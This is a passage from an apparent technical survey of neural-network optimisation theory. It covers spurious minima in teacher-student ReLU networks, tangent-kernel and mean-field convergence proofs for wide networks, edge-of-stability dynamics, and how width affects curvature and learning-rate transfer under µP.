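The splitting theorem covers only minima inherited from the narrower network, and a wider network also has new ones. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, used the symmetry between teacher units to follow whole families of minima as the networks grow. In one family, every student unit points almost directly against its own teacher vector. One extra unit turns these minima into saddles, although the downhill curvature is only about −0.0075 for large teachers. This matters little in practice, since training from standard random weights has not been seen to end there. The 6-unit trap belongs to a family in which all student units but one match the teacher. It survives one extra unit and becomes a saddle with two. The extra units create a way out but hardly lower the loss at these points. By the leading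 term of the paper's formula, going from one extra unit to two lowers it by about 0.02 per cent.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, give the most detailed account of how often training reaches each kind of trap. Since the loss depends only on lengths and angles, they tracked the overlaps (dot products) among student vectors and between student and teacher vectors. With 17 units in each network, there are 442 overlaps, however many inputs there are. They solved the exact differential equations for how the overlaps change under gradient descent with very small steps. Across 10,000 random starts, the final losses clustered at a few distinct levels. Each level corresponds to a particular number of anti-aligned units, which are student units that point against a teacher vector, as in the 6-unit trap. The table gives the percentage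 of runs that ended at each level for a teacher with 17 units.

| Anti-aligned units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09 | 59.29 | 99.63 |
| 1 | 27.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 29.05 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 18.94 | 10.83 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 0 |

With one extra unit, the traps with a single anti-aligned unit disappeared, but those with several remained, and traps with four became slightly more common. The overlaps suggest why. When one student unit is anti-aligned, one teacher vector lacks a proper match, and the extra unit can grow to match it. When two or more are anti-aligned, the extra unit in the surviving traps overlaps equally with all the unmatched teacher vectors, so it matches none of them well. Huang and colleagues stress that these traps exist only in the wider network, so adding an inactive unit to a narrower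 network's trap cannot produce them. The splitting theorem therefore does not rule them out.

The zero for a single anti-aligned unit seems to contradict Arjevani and Field, whose family of minima with one odd unit remains when one extra unit is added. The two results may be based on different counts. In a trap that Safran and Shamir found with 8 teacher units and 9 student units, seven student units match the teacher and the other two point against the eighth teacher vector, so one neglected teacher vector corresponds to two anti-aligned units. Another possibility is that the minimum exists but training almost never reaches it. Arjevani and Field note that with one extra unit this family is close to turning into saddles, and that the region of starting points leading to it shrinks quickly as that happens.

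In a separate comparison of optimisers, Huang and colleagues report that plain gradient descent reached the global minimum in only 77.50 per cent of runs with 19 units, compared with 99.48 per cent when the outgoing weights were trained as well. They do not explain the gap between 77.50 and the 99.63 in the table. The gap is too large to be chance, since the sampling error with 10,000 runs is below half a percentage point. Some runs probably ran out of time. Each run had a limit of 12 million steps, and they report severe slowdowns near saddles at 19 units for a variant that keeps every weight vector at a fixed length. If plain gradient descent slowed down in the same way, many of the 22.5 per cent of runs that missed the global minimum were unfinished rather than trapped. That would agree with Safran and Shamir, who found no traps with two extra units.

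The figure for 18 units also varies across the paper, from 57.50 to 64.18 per cent, and in one version 5.62 per cent of runs had not settled. Every version shows a large gain over the 13 per cent at equal width, but its size depends on the set-up.

Two restricted versions of gradient descent show what the extra units need to help. If every student vector must keep a fixed length, the two surplus units in a 19-unit network cannot shrink to zero, and the best loss is about 0.355 instead of zero. If the student's vectors must also stay perpendicular to one another, the matched units cannot turn towards a neglected vector, so this kind of trap cannot form. Yet training with 17 units failed completely, with final losses around 0.22. Huang and colleagues suggest that units need to overlap for a while to find the teacher's vectors. Removing the traps did not make the problem easy, as was also true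 for parity in the tree networks of the previous section.

### Finite data and other activations

Gaussian inputs vary equally in all directions, but real inputs such as images and text vary much more in some directions than in others. The families of traps also depend on a symmetrical teacher, though the symmetry need not be perfect. Arjevani and Field proved that their minima and saddles survive small changes to the teacher, and Huang and colleagues found the same loss levels, slightly spread out, with random teachers and 196 to 784 inputs. The choice of activation matters more. In a few runs with an S-shaped activation, Huang and colleagues saw no anti-aligned units. This is expected from the half-and-half argument, because reversing the input of an S-shaped unit reverses its whole output, so neither half is right.

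Two-layer networks also don't capture how deeper networks learn, where each layer must learn from features that the previous layer is still changing. Setups in which the student can copy the teacher exactly leave out noise, such as the different ways a text can continue, which keep a language model's loss above zero.

The population loss does not depend on a particular training set. With a finite set of examples, a network can be overparameterised in the other sense, with more weights than examples. Many researchers hoped that enough width would then remove every spurious minimum, and a classical theorem stated this for one hidden layer of sigmoid (smooth, S-shaped) units at least as wide as the number of examples. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) proved the theorem false in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*. For almost any inputs and any smooth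 non-linear activation, some set of labels gives the network a spurious minimum, whatever its width and depth, provided that the last hidden layer has at least two units.

Ding and his co-authors did not conclude that wide networks are hard to train, since their result requires restrictive conditions. The number of examples must exceed roughly the square of the number of inputs, which for 28-by-28-pixel images means hundreds of thousands of examples. For given inputs, the labels must also come from a set of measure zero, which random labels would almost surely miss. In a companion result, a set of labels with positive measure leads to spurious minima even when the network is wide enough to fit every example, but this result covers only a single hidden layer of sigmoid units with one input and at least five examples. With only one or two examples, there are no spurious minima for a wide class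 of activations.

It can be possible to leave such minima without going uphill. In *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018) studied sigmoid networks with one extremely wide layer followed by layers of decreasing width. They proved that every suboptimal minimum in these networks belongs to a connected set of minima, and that a path that never goes uphill leads out of that set. Sun and colleagues describe the general pattern as an absence of bad valleys and basins in wide networks. But plain gradient descent would not move along a flat path. Minibatch noise might push it along, though the existence of a path does not show that training finds it.

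### Weight decay narrows the target

Most large models train with weight decay, which in AdamW shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) studied it for two-layer ReLU networks on $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each, by adding $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. This penalty is equivalent to weight decay for plain gradient descent, but not for Adam.

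They divided the weight space into regions according to which units are active on which examples. Nearly all regions contain a global minimum and no spurious minima once the width exceeds roughly the number of on-off patterns a single unit can have across the examples, which grows like the smaller of $n^d$ and $2^n$. Earlier work had shown that, without weight decay, a width of about $n/d$ is enough to make regions with spurious minima rare. For 100 examples with 10 inputs each, $n/d$ is 10, while the number of patterns is about 7.7 trillion.

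The gap arises because many weight settings fit the data, but few do so with the smallest possible weights, as weight decay requires. The proof uses the fact that some best network has at most $n + 1$ active units. A region is good if its units include the patterns of those $n + 1$, and a network with random patterns needs an enormous number of units before it is likely to include them all.

Training can fail when this requirement isn't met. Suppose 100 inputs are perpendicular to one another, and half have positive labels and half negative. With a suitably small penalty and a million hidden units, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps has less than a one in a billion chance of reaching the global minimum, whatever the scale of the starting weights.

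Width is not enough if the starting weights are small. Boursier and colleagues constructed a family of datasets on which, with weak weight decay and small enough starting weights, training ends at a point that is not the global minimum, at any width of two or more units. The units line up in a single direction early on, and weight decay never separates them again. The landscape result should be a better guide when the starting weights are large, but they support this with intuition and experiments, not a proof. In one experiment with 100 hidden units and 5 inputs, small starting weights collapsed towards a few directions within 1,000 passes through the data. Large starting weights continued to span all five input dimensions until around ten million passes, long after the network had fitted the examples.

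A network that ends at a "spurious" point in these results still fits the training data almost perfectly, and only its weights are larger than they need to be. In the small-weight construction, it behaves like a single ReLU, a simpler function than the one with the smallest weights. Weight decay therefore makes the exact global minimum much harder to reach without making the examples harder to fit. For 100 perpendicular inputs, a network with a million units would almost certainly miss the minimum. Without weight decay, however, earlier work that Boursier and colleagues cite shows that a width proportional to the logarithm of the number of examples is enough to fit such data.

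## Proofs that very wide networks reach zero training loss

Training can succeed even when the loss landscape has many places where it could get stuck, as long as its path avoids them. In 2018 several groups used this idea to prove that gradient descent brings very wide networks to zero training loss. They followed the network's predictions from a random start and showed that the loss keeps shrinking at a steady rate, without mapping the whole landscape. In these proofs, "overparameterised" means having more weights than training examples.

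### How the tangent kernel sets the speed of training

Suppose a network with $p$ weights has to fit $n$ examples. Let $f_i$ be its output on example $i$ and $y_i$ the correct answer. The residual $r_i = f_i - y_i$ is the error on that example, and the loss is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$. The gradient of the loss is then $\sum_i r_i \nabla f_i$, and its squared length is

$$\|\nabla L\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} r_i\, r_j\, (\nabla f_i \cdot \nabla f_j) = r^\top K r, \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla f_i \cdot \nabla f_j.$$

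The $n \times n$ matrix $K$ is the tangent kernel. Each entry measures how much a weight change that raises the output on one example also raises it on another. If the outputs on two examples depend on entirely different weights, their entry is zero.

The value of $r^\top K r$ is at least $\|r\|^2$ times the smallest eigenvalue of $K$, and $\|r\|^2$ equals $2L$. So wherever the smallest eigenvalue is at least $\mu$,

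$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla L\|^2 \geq \mu L.$$

This is a version of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which dates from 1963, and Liu and colleagues built their convergence theory on it. Where it holds, the slope can be zero only if the loss is zero, so no local minimum or saddle point has positive loss. The loss surface need not be convex, and the set of solutions can be curved.

The condition also gives a speed. With a small enough learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\|\nabla L\|^2$, so

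$$L_{t+1} \leq (1 - \eta\mu)\,L_t.$$

If $\eta\mu$ is 0.01, the loss halves at least every 69 steps and falls by a factor of a million within about 1,400.

Liu and colleagues proved that the condition only has to hold in a ball around the starting point, with a radius proportional to the initial error divided by $\mu$. The ball then contains a solution, and gradient descent reaches it. A ball is enough because the steps shrink along with the loss, so the whole path has a finite length.

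This argument needs at least as many weights as examples, because the rank of $K$ cannot exceed $p$. With fewer weights, the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ is zero everywhere. With more weights, Liu and colleagues use a dimension count to estimate that the points where $K$ is singular typically form a set of only $n - 1$ dimensions. In a weight space of much higher dimension, the weights can easily avoid such a set.

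### The two-weight example, and a wider version

The network with loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$ is trained on one example, so its tangent kernel is a single number, $K = w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The kernel is singular only at the origin, which is the saddle point of the loss.

The size of $K$ explains the plateau seen earlier. At (0.01, 0.01), $K$ is 0.0002, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step lowers the loss by about 0.004 per cent. Close to (1, 1), $K$ is 2 and each step removes about 36 per cent of the remaining loss.

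Training therefore reaches a solution if $K$ stays away from zero during training. With very small steps, $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ doesn't change. This is a case of a conservation law that Simon and colleagues describe for linear networks of any depth. $K$ is always at least $|w_1^2 - w_2^2|$, so if training starts at (0.1, 0), $K$ stays at 0.01 or more and training must succeed. The only starting points that lead to the origin are those with $w_1 = -w_2$.

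Widening the network makes an unlucky start much less likely. Replace the single product with $m$ of them,

$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i w_i, \qquad K = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (a_i^2 + w_i^2),$$

and draw every weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. $K$ is now an average over the units, and its expected value is 2. With one unit, it starts below 0.5 in 22 per cent of cases. With ten units, that happens about 3 times in 10,000, and with 10,000 units $K$ is almost always within a few per cent of 2.

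Width also keeps $K$ nearly constant. Raising the output of the 10,000-unit network by 1 requires changing each weight by only about 0.005, because the small changes add up. $K$ typically changes by a few parts in 10,000.

### Why width holds the kernel still

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in fully connected networks of any depth with smooth activations, the tangent kernel at a random start approaches a fixed matrix as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide. For given inputs, this matrix depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the starting weights. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays equal to this matrix over any finite stretch of training. Each hidden unit's activation changes less as width grows, but the units' combined change is still large enough for the lower layers to learn.

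When the kernel $K$ is constant, the residuals $r$ under gradient descent with very small steps follow the linear equation $dr/dt = -Kr$. The part of the error along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the network learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first.

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proves a version for finite width. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units and output weights of $+1$ or $-1$, scaled by $1/\sqrt{m}$. In the main proof, only the hidden layer trains. For inputs of length 1, $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of inputs $i$ and $j$ times the share of units that are active on both. At infinite width this share is $(\pi - \theta)/2\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs.

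If all the inputs are perpendicular, $K$ is therefore half the identity matrix, and the network learns every example independently and at the same speed. With two inputs 10 degrees apart, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.035 instead of 0.5. Nearly all the units that respond to one input also respond to the other, so the network takes longer to learn different outputs for the two. Du and colleagues proved that the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel, $\lambda_0$, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

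They still had to show that the kernel of a finite network stays close to this one. The difficulty is that the loss shrinks only while the kernel stays put, and the kernel stays put only if the loss shrinks quickly. The proof resolves this as follows:

1. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ is at least $\lambda_0/2$, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0 t}$.
2. The gradient for each unit carries a factor $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the error that drives it fades exponentially. No unit's weight vector can therefore travel farther than $2\sqrt{n}\,\|r(0)\|/(\lambda_0\sqrt{m})$ in the whole of training.
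3. A ReLU can switch on or off for an example only if its weight vector started close to the switching point. When all the weight vectors travel a short way, few units switch, and $K$ hardly changes.
4. If $m$ is large enough, the eigenvalue can never fall to $\lambda_0/2$, because the weights would have to travel farther than the shrinking error lets them.

The kernel is safe if no weight vector travels farther than a constant times $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of an unlucky start. The initial squared error is at most of order $n/\delta$. Putting these together gives the width in the theorem, which is of order

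$$m \sim \frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}.$$

For 1,000 examples, $n^6$ alone is $10^{18}$. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability bounds and expected that sharper ones would reduce this.

### How much width the proofs need

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to deep ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones, and to SGD as well as full gradient descent. They assumed that no two inputs are identical. The required width and number of steps are polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between inputs. A concurrent proof by Du and colleagues had requirements that grew exponentially with depth for fully connected networks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that their polynomials were quite large, mostly because the proof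 had to allow for the worst case when ReLUs switch, and might not apply directly to practical networks.

Later work greatly reduced the required network size. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) proves convergence for deep ReLU networks with widths only linear in the number of examples. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) lowers the requirement to roughly as many weights as examples. The width in Liu and colleagues' theorem is larger than its linear dependence on $n$ suggests, because for a network with three hidden layers it also contains the twentieth power of the radius of the ball, and that radius grows with the total initial error.

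Classification can need far less width, because the network only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary. In *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) studied two-layer ReLU networks whose width grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of examples. They showed that about $1/\epsilon^2$ training examples and $1/\epsilon$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, suffice for a misclassification rate of $\epsilon$ on new examples. Their analysis uses the margin with which the limiting kernel separates the classes, which can distinguish true labels from random ones.

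The earlier theorems do not distinguish real labels from random ones. Du and colleagues, for example, require only that the labels are bounded. A wide enough network would even fit any training set of parity examples, although gradient descent cannot learn parity efficiently. The theorems are also consistent with the proofs that spurious minima exist at every width, because those minima can lie elsewhere on the loss surface, while a random start in a very wide network almost always has a solution nearby.

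### Treating the neurons as a population

The constant kernel depends on scaling the output by $1/\sqrt{m}$. If the scale is $1/m$ instead, the output is an average over neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x) \;\longrightarrow\; \int a\,\sigma(w \cdot x)\, d\rho(a, w),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the neurons' weights. This is the mean-field limit, a name borrowed from physics for descriptions that follow a whole population and not its individual members.

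The loss is convex as a function of $\rho$, because mixing two populations of neurons averages their outputs, and the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors. In the two-weight example, averaging the weights of the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives the saddle, but a population with half its neurons at each solution has an average product of 1 and a loss of zero.

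Convexity in this sense is not enough for a proof, because training cannot mix populations of neurons freely. Gradient descent moves each neuron continuously through weight space, so a neuron cannot jump from one place to another. For example, if every neuron starts at the origin, none of them ever moves.

Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach handled this in 2018 by requiring the starting population to cover all directions. Under some technical conditions, if the population settles down during training, it settles at a global minimum. Intuitively, whenever the loss is above its minimum, a small neuron pointing in some direction would lower it by growing, and a population that covers every direction already has neurons pointing that way. In the two-weight example, neurons near the origin whose weights have the same sign grow, and the others shrink or turn.

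This result assumes that training converges, without bounding how long that takes, and it applies to infinitely many neurons. Covering all directions also takes very many neurons in high dimensions. With 100 inputs, fewer than one random direction in $10^{15}$ lies within 45 degrees of a given one. Real neurons can turn during training, so a finite network may not need such coverage, but the theorem doesn't establish how many neurons are enough. Du and colleagues added that its version for ReLU networks was only formal, not fully rigorous. They also discussed a related analysis by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, which describes SGD on the population loss by a partial differential equation, and said it was unclear whether this could explain how networks fit a finite training set.

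| | Constant-kernel limit | Mean-field limit |
|---|---|---|
| Output scale | $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ | $1/\text{width}$ |
| Output at the start | random, ordinary size | close to zero |
| Movement of each neuron | shrinks as width grows | stays substantial |
| Hidden features | almost fixed | adapt to the data |
| What the proofs give | zero training loss, at a known rate and a finite width | a global minimum if training settles, with no rate |

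### The objection that successful networks learn features

The table also points to the main weakness of the constant-kernel proofs. If the hidden layers hardly change, the network keeps its random initial features and only learns how to combine them. Simon and colleagues note that definitions of feature learning differ, but that all of them require the hidden activations on a given example to change during training, which does not happen in the constant-kernel limit.

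Chizat and others named this regime "lazy" in 2019 and showed that it does not require great width. Multiplying the output of a small network by a large number has a similar effect. The two-weight network shows why. Let its output be $\alpha w_1 w_2$, with a target of 1, and start at (1, 0):

- If $\alpha = 1$, training ends near (1.27, 0.79), and the tangent kernel more than doubles, from 1 to 2.24.
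- If $\alpha = 100$, training ends near (1.00005, 0.01), and the kernel rises by 0.02 per cent.

Both networks reach zero loss, but the second network's weights barely move, because a tiny change is enough when the multiplier is large.

Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment of this kind with a student network of 200 ReLU units learning from a teacher with three. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weight vectors grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also fell, but the vectors hardly moved.

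Lazy networks do worse on new data. According to Simon and colleagues, linearised networks often need far more examples than real ones, and for some structured targets, fully non-linear networks provably learn from fewer examples than any fixed-kernel method. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite follow-up work in which a three-layer residual network learns targets that no kernel method can learn as efficiently. The theory still gives a useful lower bound on performance. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that gradient descent on deep ReLU networks can do at least about as well on new data as classical kernel methods.

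The objection applies more to the constant kernel than to the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. When $\alpha$ is 1, the kernel of the two-weight network changes a great deal but never falls below its starting value of 1, so the loss still shrinks at a guaranteed rate. In a more realistic case, Liu and colleagues show that wide networks with a non-linear output layer satisfy the condition around a random start, even though their kernel is generally not close to constant. Their proof relies on the layers below the output being nearly linear in their weights, so it does not cover networks that learn features strongly.

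### What researchers regard as settled

Simon and colleagues consider the contrast between lazy and feature-learning (or "rich") training a central finding of the theory. They think the lazy limit is probably the wrong one for understanding real networks. They also report wide agreement that infinitely wide networks can learn features, since later work extended the $1/\text{width}$ scaling from shallow networks to networks of any depth. No one has yet solved a general model that is non-linear in both the data and the weights.

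They are more cautious about whether real networks are close to either limit. Many theorists believe that a finite network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, much as a computer simulation on a grid approximates a continuous fluid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and list it as an open question. Evidence that finite size has a general benefit that nothing else can provide would refute it.

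They also point out that a network whose width goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed can fit its data perfectly, so this limit cannot reproduce the steady improvement with size that engineers see in language models. A limit in which the dataset and the number of weights grow together may be needed.

### Why the theorems fit language-model pretraining poorly

OLMo 2 7B had hundreds of training tokens for every weight, so more than 99.8 per cent of its tangent kernel's eigenvalues over those tokens must be exactly zero. Better starting weights cannot fix this by increasing $\mu$.

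Pretraining also violates the theorems' assumptions about data. The theorems exclude identical inputs with different labels, which occur when texts begin the same way but continue differently. They also assume repeated passes over a fixed set of examples, which pretraining usually does not involve. The theorems described so far cover fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, so attention needs separate proofs.

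Liu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and proposed a weaker condition, in which $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla L\|^2 \geq \mu L$ has to hold only while the loss is above some threshold $\epsilon$. Gradient descent then brings the loss down to $\epsilon$ at the same exponential rate. They conjecture that many large models behave as if they were overparameterised throughout training, even though no setting of the weights fits all the data.

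The conjecture is consistent with the algebra, because the speed of training depends on $r^\top K r$ for the network's actual errors $r$. Zero eigenvalues therefore don't prevent fast training while most of the error lies in directions where $K$ is large. But the error would have to stay mostly in such directions throughout training, and nobody has proved this for a language model. The threshold must also be above the lowest loss the model can reach, because the gradient is zero there and the loss is not. The condition would therefore explain rapid early progress but would not show that training ends near the best possible loss.

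The theory may apply better to fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Such datasets often contain far fewer tokens than the model has weights, and Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are nearly linear in their weights during fine-tuning.

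## Curvature, step size and stability as models grow

The convergence proofs for very wide networks assume a learning rate small enough for the loss to fall at every step. The largest such rate depends on curvature, because a step that works in a wide valley can overshoot in a narrow one. Measurements give mixed support to the common explanation that large models train easily because their loss landscapes are smoother, which would allow larger steps.

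### The largest stable step

On a parabola with curvature $\lambda$, as near a saddle, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error $x$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2, \qquad x \leftarrow x - \eta\lambda x = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x.$$

The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\eta < 2/\lambda$. If $\lambda = 10$, the limit is 0.2. With $\eta = 0.19$ the factor is −0.9, so the error changes sign at every step but falls to about 0.5 per cent of its original size in 50 steps. With $\eta = 0.21$ the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the error is 117 times its original size.

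Near a minimum, a loss surface behaves like one such parabola for each eigenvector of the Hessian, and all of them share one learning rate. The sharpest direction limits that learning rate to 2 divided by the sharpness, and the flattest direction determines how long training takes. The ratio of the sharpest curvature to the flattest is the condition number. With a condition number of 1,000 and a learning rate at half the limit, the error in the flattest direction takes 693 steps to halve. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that this kind of poor conditioning slowed down large models.

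The same limit applies away from a minimum. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives it from the update rule by comparing each step with the one before. If the Hessian is $H$, the next step is roughly $(I - \eta H)$ times the current one, so steps along an eigenvector grow once its eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$. For two-layer linear networks, the derivation takes the same form at every width. Width can therefore change the sharpness but not the rule that links sharpness to the largest stable step.

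### Training at the edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that when every step uses the full dataset, the sharpness rises during training until it reaches this limit, $2/\eta$, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. They called the rise progressive sharpening. The sharpness then hovered around the limit, while the loss bounced up and down from step to step but fell over longer stretches. The weights did not diverge, and training did not jump to a flatter region and stay there. When Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate, the sharpness climbed again and stopped at the new, higher limit.

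The two-weight network, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$, shows how training can recover from a learning rate that is too large. At (5, 0.1) the sharpness is about 25, so the largest stable learning rate is about 0.08. With a learning rate of 0.1, the loss rises from 0.125 to 8.7 in six steps, then falls sharply. The weights settle near (3.55, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.7, low enough for a learning rate of 0.1 to be stable.

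Suppose $w_2$ is bouncing from side to side and is currently $x$ above its ideal value of $1/w_1$. The error in the output is then $w_1x$, and the next step changes $w_1$ by

$$-\eta\,(w_1x)\left(\tfrac{1}{w_1} + x\right) = -\eta\,(x + w_1x^2).$$

The term in $x$ changes sign with each bounce and largely cancels, but the term in $x^2$ always makes $w_1$ smaller. The sharpness is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, and $w_1$ dominates it, so the bouncing reduces the sharpness until the step is stable again.

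The same thing happens on a general loss surface. At a distance $x$ from the valley floor, along the sharpest direction $u$, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla L + x\lambda u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the sharpness. The last term does not change sign when $x$ does, so gradient descent moves steadily towards lower sharpness for as long as it bounces. Damian, Nichani and Lee, in *Self-Stabilization*, used this effect to explain why training at the edge is orderly and not chaotic.

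The two-weight network ends well below its limit of 20, whereas real networks end just under theirs. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, noted that training on well-understood problems such as two-layer networks and matrix factorisation often ends further below the limit than it does for real networks. They constructed a simple function on which training ends close to the limit, and proved why.

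In real networks the sharpness keeps rising again, and researchers understand this rise, called progressive sharpening, less well than the recovery. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that earlier accounts assumed progressive sharpening without defining its mechanism. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that it occurs in one very small classifier. The classification loss curves most where the network's output favors neither class, and training moves this classifier's outputs for some examples closer to that point, so the sharpness rises past $2/\eta$. The theorem covers only a narrow set of starting weights.

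*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that sharpening is stronger with more training examples, more layers and larger batches. It omits width because the evidence about its effect conflicts.

This behaviour complicates comparisons between models. Once training reaches the edge of stability, the sharpness is close to $2/\eta$ whatever the model, so two networks of very different sizes can have nearly the same sharpness just because they use the same learning rate.

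### How extra width can reduce curvature

A wider network can represent the same function in more ways, some of them flatter. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, worked out how splitting a neuron changes the Hessian at a perfect solution. They use "overparameterised" to mean wider than the target function requires.

Suppose each of $m$ copies keeps the original incoming weights and takes $1/m$ of the outgoing weights. As before, each copy's incoming weights receive only a share of the original gradient, here $1/m$, while the gradients of the outgoing weights do not change. The nonzero eigenvalues of the new Hessian are those of

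$$K^{1/2} H K^{1/2},$$

where $H$ is the old Hessian and $K$ is a diagonal matrix. Its entries are $1/m$ for the copied weights, $m$ for the divided weights and 1 for all others. In numerical mathematics, multiplying a problem by a diagonal matrix to even out its curvature is called diagonal preconditioning. Adam's division by recent gradient sizes does something similar.

If a neuron's incoming weight has curvature 100, its outgoing weight has curvature 1, and the two do not interact, replacing the neuron with ten copies changes both curvatures to 10. The condition number falls from 100 to 1, and the largest stable step grows from 0.02 to 0.2.

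Splitting does not always help. If both weights already had curvature 10, ten copies would change the curvatures to 1 and 100. The method also works poorly if the steep directions mix many weights, because a diagonal matrix can only stretch or shrink the surface along the axes. Sareen and colleagues found that the Hessian's eigenvectors after training line up with single weights more than random directions would.

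Making a network wider does not always make its flattest solution flatter. For a network $f = \sum_i a_iw_i$ trained to output 1, the sharpness at a solution is $\sum_i (a_i^2 + w_i^2)$, which is at least $2\sum_i a_iw_i = 2$ however many units there are.

The theorem establishes that well-conditioned solutions exist, but Sareen and colleagues note that it does not prove that gradient descent finds them. Their experiments suggest that it often does. They trained students with 8 to 64 hidden units per layer to copy a teacher with 8. As the students became wider, the largest eigenvalue and the condition number at the end of training fell, and training took fewer steps, with both SGD and Adam. Convolutional networks and small transformers showed similar trends, as did networks trained directly on data, including an image classifier that could not fit all its training examples. The classifier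 result is relevant to language models, which cannot fit all their training data either, although the theorem assumes a loss of zero.

These networks were tiny by current standards. The widest transformer had vectors of 128 numbers and learned to predict the characters of *Alice in Wonderland*. In the teacher-student experiments on fully connected networks, Sareen and colleagues also used a scaling rule called µP, which changes how curvature depends on width.

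### What pictures of the landscape show

Much of the intuition that large networks have smooth loss landscapes comes from plots of the loss along one or two random directions in weight space. Hao Li and colleagues popularised the method in 2018. They saw smoother surfaces around wider image networks and much rougher ones around deeper networks, unless the networks had skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They rescaled each direction to match the size of the weights, because a step of a given size changes large weights proportionally less and can make the surface look flatter.

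Such a picture shows average curvature more than sharpness. The curvature along a random direction of length 1 is, on average, the mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If a million-weight network has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest are zero, a random slice has a curvature of about 0.0001 and looks flat, but gradient descent with a learning rate above 0.02 would be unstable there. These pictures can reveal large-scale roughness that the Hessian at one point misses, but they are a poor guide to the largest stable step.

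### Learning rates that transfer from small models to large ones

How curvature changes with width depends on the scaling of the weights and the output. The network $f = \sum_i a_iw_i$ with $m$ units is simple enough to analyze by hand under each scaling. Near a solution, its sharpness roughly equals its tangent kernel.

| Scaling | Sharpness | Largest stable step | Change in a typical output weight that raises the output by 1 |
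|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional: no multiplier, output weights start near $1/\sqrt{m}$ | about $m$ | about $2/m$ | about $1/m$ |
| Constant-kernel: output multiplied by $1/\sqrt{m}$ | about 2 | about 1 | about $1/(2\sqrt{m})$ |
| µP: output multiplied by $1/m$ | about $2/m$ | about $m$ | about ½ |

With conventional scaling, the loss curves more sharply in the wider network. Widening the network from 100 to 10,000 units reduces the largest stable learning rate from about 0.02 to 0.0002. An engineer who kept the same learning rate would conclude that large networks are harder to train.

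µP, short for maximal update parametrisation, multiplies the output by $1/m$ and the learning rate by $m$. If the learning rate is $\eta_0 m$, its product with the sharpness is about $2\eta_0$ at every width, so the limit on $\eta_0$ does not depend on the size of the network. As in the mean-field limit, the network can still learn features. Greg Yang and colleagues showed in 2022 that engineers can therefore tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much wider one. Adam needs its own version of the rules.

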